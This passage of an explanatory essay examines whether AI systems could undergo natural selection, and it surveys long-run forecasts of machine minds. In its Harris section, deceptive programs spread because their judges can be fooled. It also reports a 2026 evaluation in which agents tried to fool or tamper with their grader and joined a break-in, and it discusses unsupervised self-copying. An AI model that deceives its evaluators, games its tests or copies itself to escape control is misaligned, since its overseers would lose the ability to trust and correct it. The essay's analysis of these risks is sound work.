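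Mutations in Tierra were small and random, but an AI system that designs its successor could change almost everything at once. Harris modelled this case mathematically as a branching tree of all possible designs, in which each program has some probability of proposing each of its possible successors. People cannot control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness. The tree only branches forwards, so a line of programs never returns to an earlier point.

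Fitness need not rise under these conditions. Suppose people start with ten copies each of two programs. Program A is excellent at its job, so people run three successors for every copy, but it designs mediocre programs, and every later program in its line has only one successor. Program B has only one successor per copy, but it designs better programs, and every later program in its line has two.

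| Generation | Descendants of A | Descendants of B | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (the originals) | 10 (the originals) | 2.00 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 30 | 5,120 | 1.99 |

Average fitness falls at first because A is better at its job than at designing programs. B's line wins because long-run success depends on how fast a whole line grows. Harris calls this growth factor the lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B. If every program designed a slightly worse one, fitness could keep falling forever.

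Engineers would probably keep a copy of A in practice. Harris shows that something similar, called locking, is enough to make fitness rise. Under locking, every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only exact copies. In the example, if one successor in ten were locked, about 59,000 of the 64,000 programs in the tenth generation would be exact copies of A. Harris proves that with locking, average fitness approaches the highest value any line can reach, as long as fitness has an upper limit.

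High fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving the people who judge it. The next table starts with equal numbers of four types of program, each of which produces only its own type.

| Type | Fitness from ability | Fitness from deception | Total fitness | Share after ten generations |
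|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and deceptive | 4 | 1 | 5 | 90% |
| Able and honest | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| Weak and deceptive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Weak and honest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.01% |

The judges wanted able programs, but their choices also favored deception. Even a small advantage from deception is enough for it to spread, because the advantage compounds every generation. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. In the example, a test that measured only ability would leave each of the two able types with about half the population, so deception would stop spreading but would not disappear. Harris acknowledges that programs might also learn to cheat on the test. Some useful abilities also have no objective test.

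In this highly simplified model, programs do not communicate, combine their designs or change their methods in response to what people do, and their ability does not affect their skill at deception. The result about deception does not depend much on these simplifications, because programs that fool people have an advantage whenever a judge can be fooled. A high average offers little protection if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

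### Would dependence on people keep machines helpful?

Boudry expects a struggle with feral AI to resemble the one with computer viruses, in which attackers and defenders keep adapting and neither side wins for good. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, so the comparison is less reassuring if machines could survive without people. Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because their existence depended on ours.

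Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when Butler would be right. AI systems in the model can use resources to help people or use them only to copy themselves. AI's dependence on people is not enough for selection to favour helping. If AI makes people richer and they respond by buying more computers for every kind of AI, the kinds that only copy themselves benefit just as much without using any resources to help.

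Helping people can still spread if it works as insurance against rare disasters. Copies of one model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so one fault can affect them all. Suppose a selfish line of AI systems doubles each generation, while a helpful line grows only 1.8-fold because it spends some of its resources on people. In every tenth generation, instead of growth, a fault destroys 99% of each line, but people then restore the helpful line to half its size before the fault. If each line starts with one copy, after ten generations the selfish line has about five copies and the helpful line has about 99.

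The advantage disappears if people cannot tell the lines apart and restore half of both, because the selfish line then has 256 copies. It also has 256 if it learns to restore itself equally well. Lo and Zhao's model has corresponding limits. When restoration is the only help people give, natural selection favours no helpfulness if people identify helpful systems too inaccurately or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves. Between these limits, it can favour a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour.

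Evolution can also remove the conditions that made helping worthwhile. A growing AI population has to share a limited amount of human help, so each copy gets less of it. People are also tempted to let others check which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits. The helpfulness that survives may be too little to keep the human population from declining. But if AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, a decline in the human population weakens them too, and in this model they cannot drive people to extinction.

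Lo and Zhao also find that harsher penalties for selfish systems do not always help. If evaluators make mistakes, strong penalties can let systems gain more by looking helpful or evading control than by being helpful, as happened with Ofria's test. They mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The episode shows that agents can get past real controls, but it is not an example of natural selection, since there is no sign that the break-in led to those agents having any descendants.

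### What would have to be true

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators ask whether an AI system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. It also proposes that assessments cover the whole system around a model, including its memory, tools and access to other computers. The table combines the paper's criteria with the conditions the other arguments depend on.

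| Condition | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Systems differ, and later ones inherit the differences through weights, code, prompts or memories | Yes |
| Some variants leave more copies than others | Yes, but people make most of the decisions |
| Systems can act on other computers | Yes, for many agents |
| Systems can copy themselves without permission | Some have done so in tests, as Müller and colleagues note |
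| Copies can get enough computing power to keep going without human support | No publicly known case of lasting success |
| Copies reproduce and vary for many generations without people choosing among them | Only in closed experiments such as Tierra |
| People cannot find and delete all the copies | Unknown, since no such population has appeared |

Lewontin's conditions therefore already hold, as Hendrycks said, but most of the conditions for selection without human control do not, so AI development is currently closer to breeding than to natural selection. The remaining conditions depend largely on abilities such as running software, managing computers and working for long periods without help, which developers are trying to improve for other reasons.

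People could also stop controlling selection even if no AI system escapes. Hendrycks describes companies that check an AI system's decisions carefully at first and stop after months without a mistake. If they also let AI systems choose which successors to train and run, people would still own the computers but would no longer be doing the selecting. Boudry and Friederich reply that intelligent machines would plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. But competition decides which companies survive even though companies plan carefully, and planning by each competing machine would likewise not put anyone in charge of the overall result.

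Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's ancestry, and they would forbid AI systems to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and want central human control over all AI reproduction, which would be hard to achieve for models people have already downloaded. Boudry thinks the danger is much further off than they do, but he expects somebody will eventually release a self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose.

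## What might intelligence become after a long evolution of machines?

Forecasts about the distant future of machines come largely from people who think about aliens. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if other species have built intelligent machines, some of those machines may have been evolving since before the Earth existed. Nobody has detected such machines, so the accuracy of these forecasts depends on their assumptions.

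### A head start of billions of years

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) argues that we may live in a "postbiological" universe, where most intelligence has moved from living bodies to machines. He puts the age of the universe at 13.7 billion years and the formation of the oldest Sun-like stars at about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first intelligent species could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago.

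Dick next assumes that technological civilisations can last a long time. Ours is the only known example, and it has had radio for about a century. A comet or asteroid big enough to bring down a civilisation might strike every 300,000 years, but a civilisation that had settled in space could survive the impact.

Dick's last premise is that culture changes much faster than genes and tends to produce better minds. He calls this the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." Knowledge gives people and societies an advantage, so a society that could build better minds but chose not to would be at risk from those that did. Genetic engineering can improve only the brain we already have, so Dick expects AI to go further. He thinks a civilisation would almost certainly change from biological to machine intelligence within 1,000 years of its first computers.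 If it then lasted a billion years, it would have been biological for only a millionth of that time, so only about one civilisation in a million would be biological today.

A few exceptions would greatly change Dick's estimate. If one civilisation in 100 stayed biological and lasted as long as the rest, about 1% of civilisations would be biological, which is 10,000 times his figure. The Intelligence Principle is most convincing where societies compete, because a world with a single government could ban better minds without falling behind a rival. Dick accepts that nobody has a theory of cultural evolution good enough to predict even our own future. He also assumes that machines can match human intelligence, which was much more controversial in 2003 than it is now.

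Dick expects minds very unlike ours, perhaps so different that we could not communicate with them. A machine can copy all its knowledge to its successor, so the gap between their minds and ours would keep growing. This assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible, and that progress doesn't slow to a halt once the easy improvements are gone.

### Minds that may feel nothing

The British astronomer Martin Rees reaches a similar conclusion in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*. Human technological civilisation is only centuries old, he writes, and machines may overtake us within another century or two. If they then last for billions of years, the biological phase will be short by comparison, so any alien signal we pick up will probably come from machines. In BBC's *If alien life is artificially intelligent, it may be stranger* (2023), Rees also suggests that electronic minds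 might understand parts of reality that we cannot, just as a monkey cannot understand quantum theory.

The comparison with monkeys may exaggerate the gap. Nobody can teach a monkey any quantum theory, but the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have learned something from them. But chess is a small subject, and a machine that had been improving for a billion years might have ideas that no human could be taught.

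In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider suggests that the first machines to surpass their makers in everything might have a structure loosely based on their makers' brains, and might keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction. Some might choose to stay that way, but any that kept redesigning themselves could soon become unrecognisable.

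Schneider also doubts that such minds would have experiences. Silicon may be unable to support consciousness, though functionalists reject this possibility. Even if silicon can support it, builders might avoid making conscious machines, because sending a robot with feelings to clean up a nuclear reactor or fight a war could look like slavery. And a machine that redesigned itself might eliminate experience to become more efficient. People pay conscious attention mainly to what is new or difficult, so an experienced driver hardly notices driving on a familiar road. Schneider reasons that a machine that had mastered everything would no longer need such attention.

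This last argument assumes that nothing can surprise the machine, but rivals as clever as it is would keep surprising it. Yet chess programs cope with new positions, and few people think they are conscious, so even handling surprises may not require experience. The argument about builders is weak because they would have to know what makes a machine conscious to avoid making one, and philosophers on Earth have not settled that.

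Schwitzgebel is more willing than Schneider to believe that aliens are conscious. In *A Reason to Be More Skeptical of Robot Consciousness Than Alien Consciousness*, he writes that he would almost certainly consider visiting aliens conscious if they behaved anything like us, even if he knew almost nothing about how they worked inside. He has in mind visitors who have spaceships and animal-like bodies and who seem to cooperate, use language and plan. Schneider's machines might fit this description except for the bodies, so the two philosophers could watch the same visitors and disagree about whether they were conscious.

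### Would competition keep machines familiar?

Rees and Schneider write mostly about what a machine mind could become, while the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum considers what would happen in a population of them. In an extract from *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021) that Nautilus published, he accepts that designed life could escape some of the limits of natural selection. Robot gazelles that knew longer legs were better could build them without waiting for a lucky mutation. They would also have no useless leftovers like our wisdom teeth. But robot lions could redesign themselves too, so predators would still threaten the gazelles.

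Even well-designed machines would differ from one another. Kershenbaum imagines an intelligent probe that lands on a planet and builds more probes. Even if it never made a copying error, it might design one daughter to swim and another to fly. The swimmer might then build one daughter for deep water and another for shallow. After a long time the planet would have a great variety of machines, all competing for limited materials. The machines would still face trade-offs, so Kershenbaum thinks they would be unlikely to design themselves to live forever.

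His main argument comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. "If exploitation pays, exploitation will happen," he writes. Suppose each of ten machines can spend 1 unit of energy to make a discovery worth 3 units, and all ten share the benefits equally. If all ten contribute, each gains 2 units. If only nine contribute, the one that doesn't gains 2.7. Greater intelligence does not change these numbers, though it might help the machines catch and exclude cheats, as people do.

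However, a machine gains from cheating only if it cares about its own share. If all ten cared only about the group's total, none would have a reason to cheat, because each contribution adds a net 2 units to that total. So Kershenbaum and the others differ mainly in whether they expect many machines with separate interests. If one machine took over its planet, or all the machines shared a single goal, his argument would be much weaker. Even if machines did keep separate interests, Dick and Rees could still be right that the machines would think in ways we could not follow.

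Kershenbaum predicts that machines will be more like us than the others predict, but only in how they deal with one another. Parasites evolved among the tiny programs in Tierra, so exploitation does not require a mind. A zoologist might recognise the machines' rivalries and alliances without understanding their thoughts, and the argument does not imply that a machine would resent being cheated.

He also takes some comfort from seeing no sign in the night sky that intelligent machines have spread across the universe. But the sky would look the same if nobody had ever built such machines or, as Schneider thinks possible, if they were there and we could not recognise them.

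### A future with nobody to enjoy it

Competition could also remove most of what people value in a mind. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this might happen, as possibilities to guard against rather than predictions.

One scenario begins with uploads, which are minds copied from human brains into computers. An upload might hire a specialised program to do arithmetic, then another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its decisions. If specialised programs do every job better than a whole humanlike mind, uploads that depend on them will outcompete the rest, until no part of the economy is a person. The economy might then be extremely complex and productive, but nobody in it would enjoy the results.

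In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that people may enjoy humour, art and dancing partly because our ancestors used them to show off abilities that are hard to fake. Minds with a more efficient way to prove their abilities could give up these activities. Kershenbaum, discussing Bostrom's views, compares this to replacing birdsong and peacock feathers with an email, plus some checks that its claims are true. He doubts that it would work, because even the cleverest system can be exploited. If he is right, wasteful displays might survive among machines, but we would not necessarily enjoy them. For example, a machine could show that it had resources to spare by using electricity on pointless calculations.

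A small difference in efficiency would matter over a long time. Suppose one group of minds increases its resources by 2% a year. A second group starts with the same resources but spends a tenth of its gains on music and friendship, and so grows by 1.8%. After 1,000 years, the second group would own about 12% of their combined resources.

Bostrom concludes that if competition does favour such minds, only global coordination could prevent this outcome, because a country that protected music and friendship by itself would gradually lose ground to countries that did not. He calls such an arrangement a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, or even a set of rules with effective means of enforcement, and it might tax some kinds of minds and subsidise others. It would have to exist before the most efficient competitors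 became too powerful to control.

A group can lose share without going extinct, and in the example the second group would still have over 50 million times as much as it started with. Its members would be in danger only when growth stopped and others could take what they had, so secure property rights might protect them. But somebody would have to enforce those rights against richer and more powerful rivals, which would again require coordination.

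Minds that loved music might also survive by competing as hard as everyone else for a million years and enjoying themselves afterwards. But their love of music would have to last through countless redesigns, and the competition might never end. Enjoyment might also help them compete, since play helps young animals learn and curiosity leads people to discoveries that nobody asked them to make. In his scenarios, Bostrom assumes that specialised programs could provide these benefits with fewer resources.

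The most serious problem is with the proposed remedy, a singleton. Unlike a bad government, a bad singleton would have no neighbours to defeat or overtake it, so its mistakes could last as long as it did. A singleton would also remove the pressure behind Dick's Intelligence Principle, because a civilisation without rivals could stop improving its minds without falling behind. Bostrom's scenarios therefore lead to minds much less like ours only if competition continues without limits and the things we value use more resources than they bring in.

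### People and machines as one reproducing unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers whether people and machines might instead become parts of the same thing. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something larger that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells joined into animals, and two ancient microbes merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. For such a transition to happen, the wholes themselves have to meet Lewontin's conditions.

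Parts can be made to reproduce as a unit even if they have no prior tendency to reproduce together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing green and the other red. The experimenters grew mixtures of the two in 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they discarded mixtures at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest mixtures, which had the most equal numbers of red and green, both strains survived. The experimenters' rule alone made each mixture reproduce as a unit.

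Rainey thinks a law could do the same for people and AI. If everyone had to carry an AI device and copy its contents, shaped by years of use, to a device for each child, families would pass on a particular AI along with their genes. If some combinations of person and AI led to more surviving children, natural selection would favour them, and people and devices might come to depend on each other completely. Rainey considers such transitions "imminently realizable" and worries that governments or religious groups might tamper with what parents pass on.

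Such a law could take effect quickly, but selection under it would be slow. In the earlier example of bacteria, a trait with a 10% fitness advantage took about 23 generations to reach half the population. At 25 years per human generation, that would take nearly 600 years, and Rees expects machines to overtake people long before then. The devices could adapt to their owners much faster by learning, but they would not need a family line for that. Parents would also have little reason to give a child software that was a generation out of date.

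In 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg compared the possible result to the complex cell, which arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply its energy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might likewise provide reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. Hochberg says this would not necessarily be a threat, because many past transitions produced more stable forms of organisation despite a loss of autonomy. However, that stability may not benefit the parts that lose their autonomy.

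Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds that having created AI would not protect us, because selection on a combined unit does not depend on which part came first. Something that begins inside a living thing can also become a separate lineage. A cancer that spreads between dogs, for example, began as a single animal's cells and has been evolving ever since. Rainey considers three ways people and AI might combine.

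| Route | What reproduces | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems shape how people live and who has children | Only people | Any reproduction of people and AI as a unit |
| AI systems that copy themselves form partnerships with people | People and AI, separately at first | AI lineages that sustain themselves, and a bond that makes the partners reproduce together |
| Parents pass their AI on to their children | Each person together with their AI | A reliable rule that children receive a copy of their parents' AI |

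Today's AI systems fit the first route best. Millions of people use the same few models, and companies replace those models for everyone at once, so families have little distinctive AI to pass on. A model also doesn't disappear when its users have no children. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey sets out what a transition would require and does not predict one.

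A combined unit might not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats this as a separate question, which requires an account of how the parts would have to work together. For instance, a honeybee colony reproduces as a unit, but this does not show that the colony thinks.

If AI still needed people to reproduce, human minds would survive as part of the unit. They would be more like ours than the minds in Dick's forecast, but selection could still change them. Rainey gives the example of businesses, which compete but do not normally have offspring. If a company's AI held all its routines, knowledge and training methods, somebody could copy the AI to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and build a similar company. This could take months instead of a human generation. Companies that copied themselves most reliably would spread,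 and they would tend to hire and keep people who did what the AI told them.
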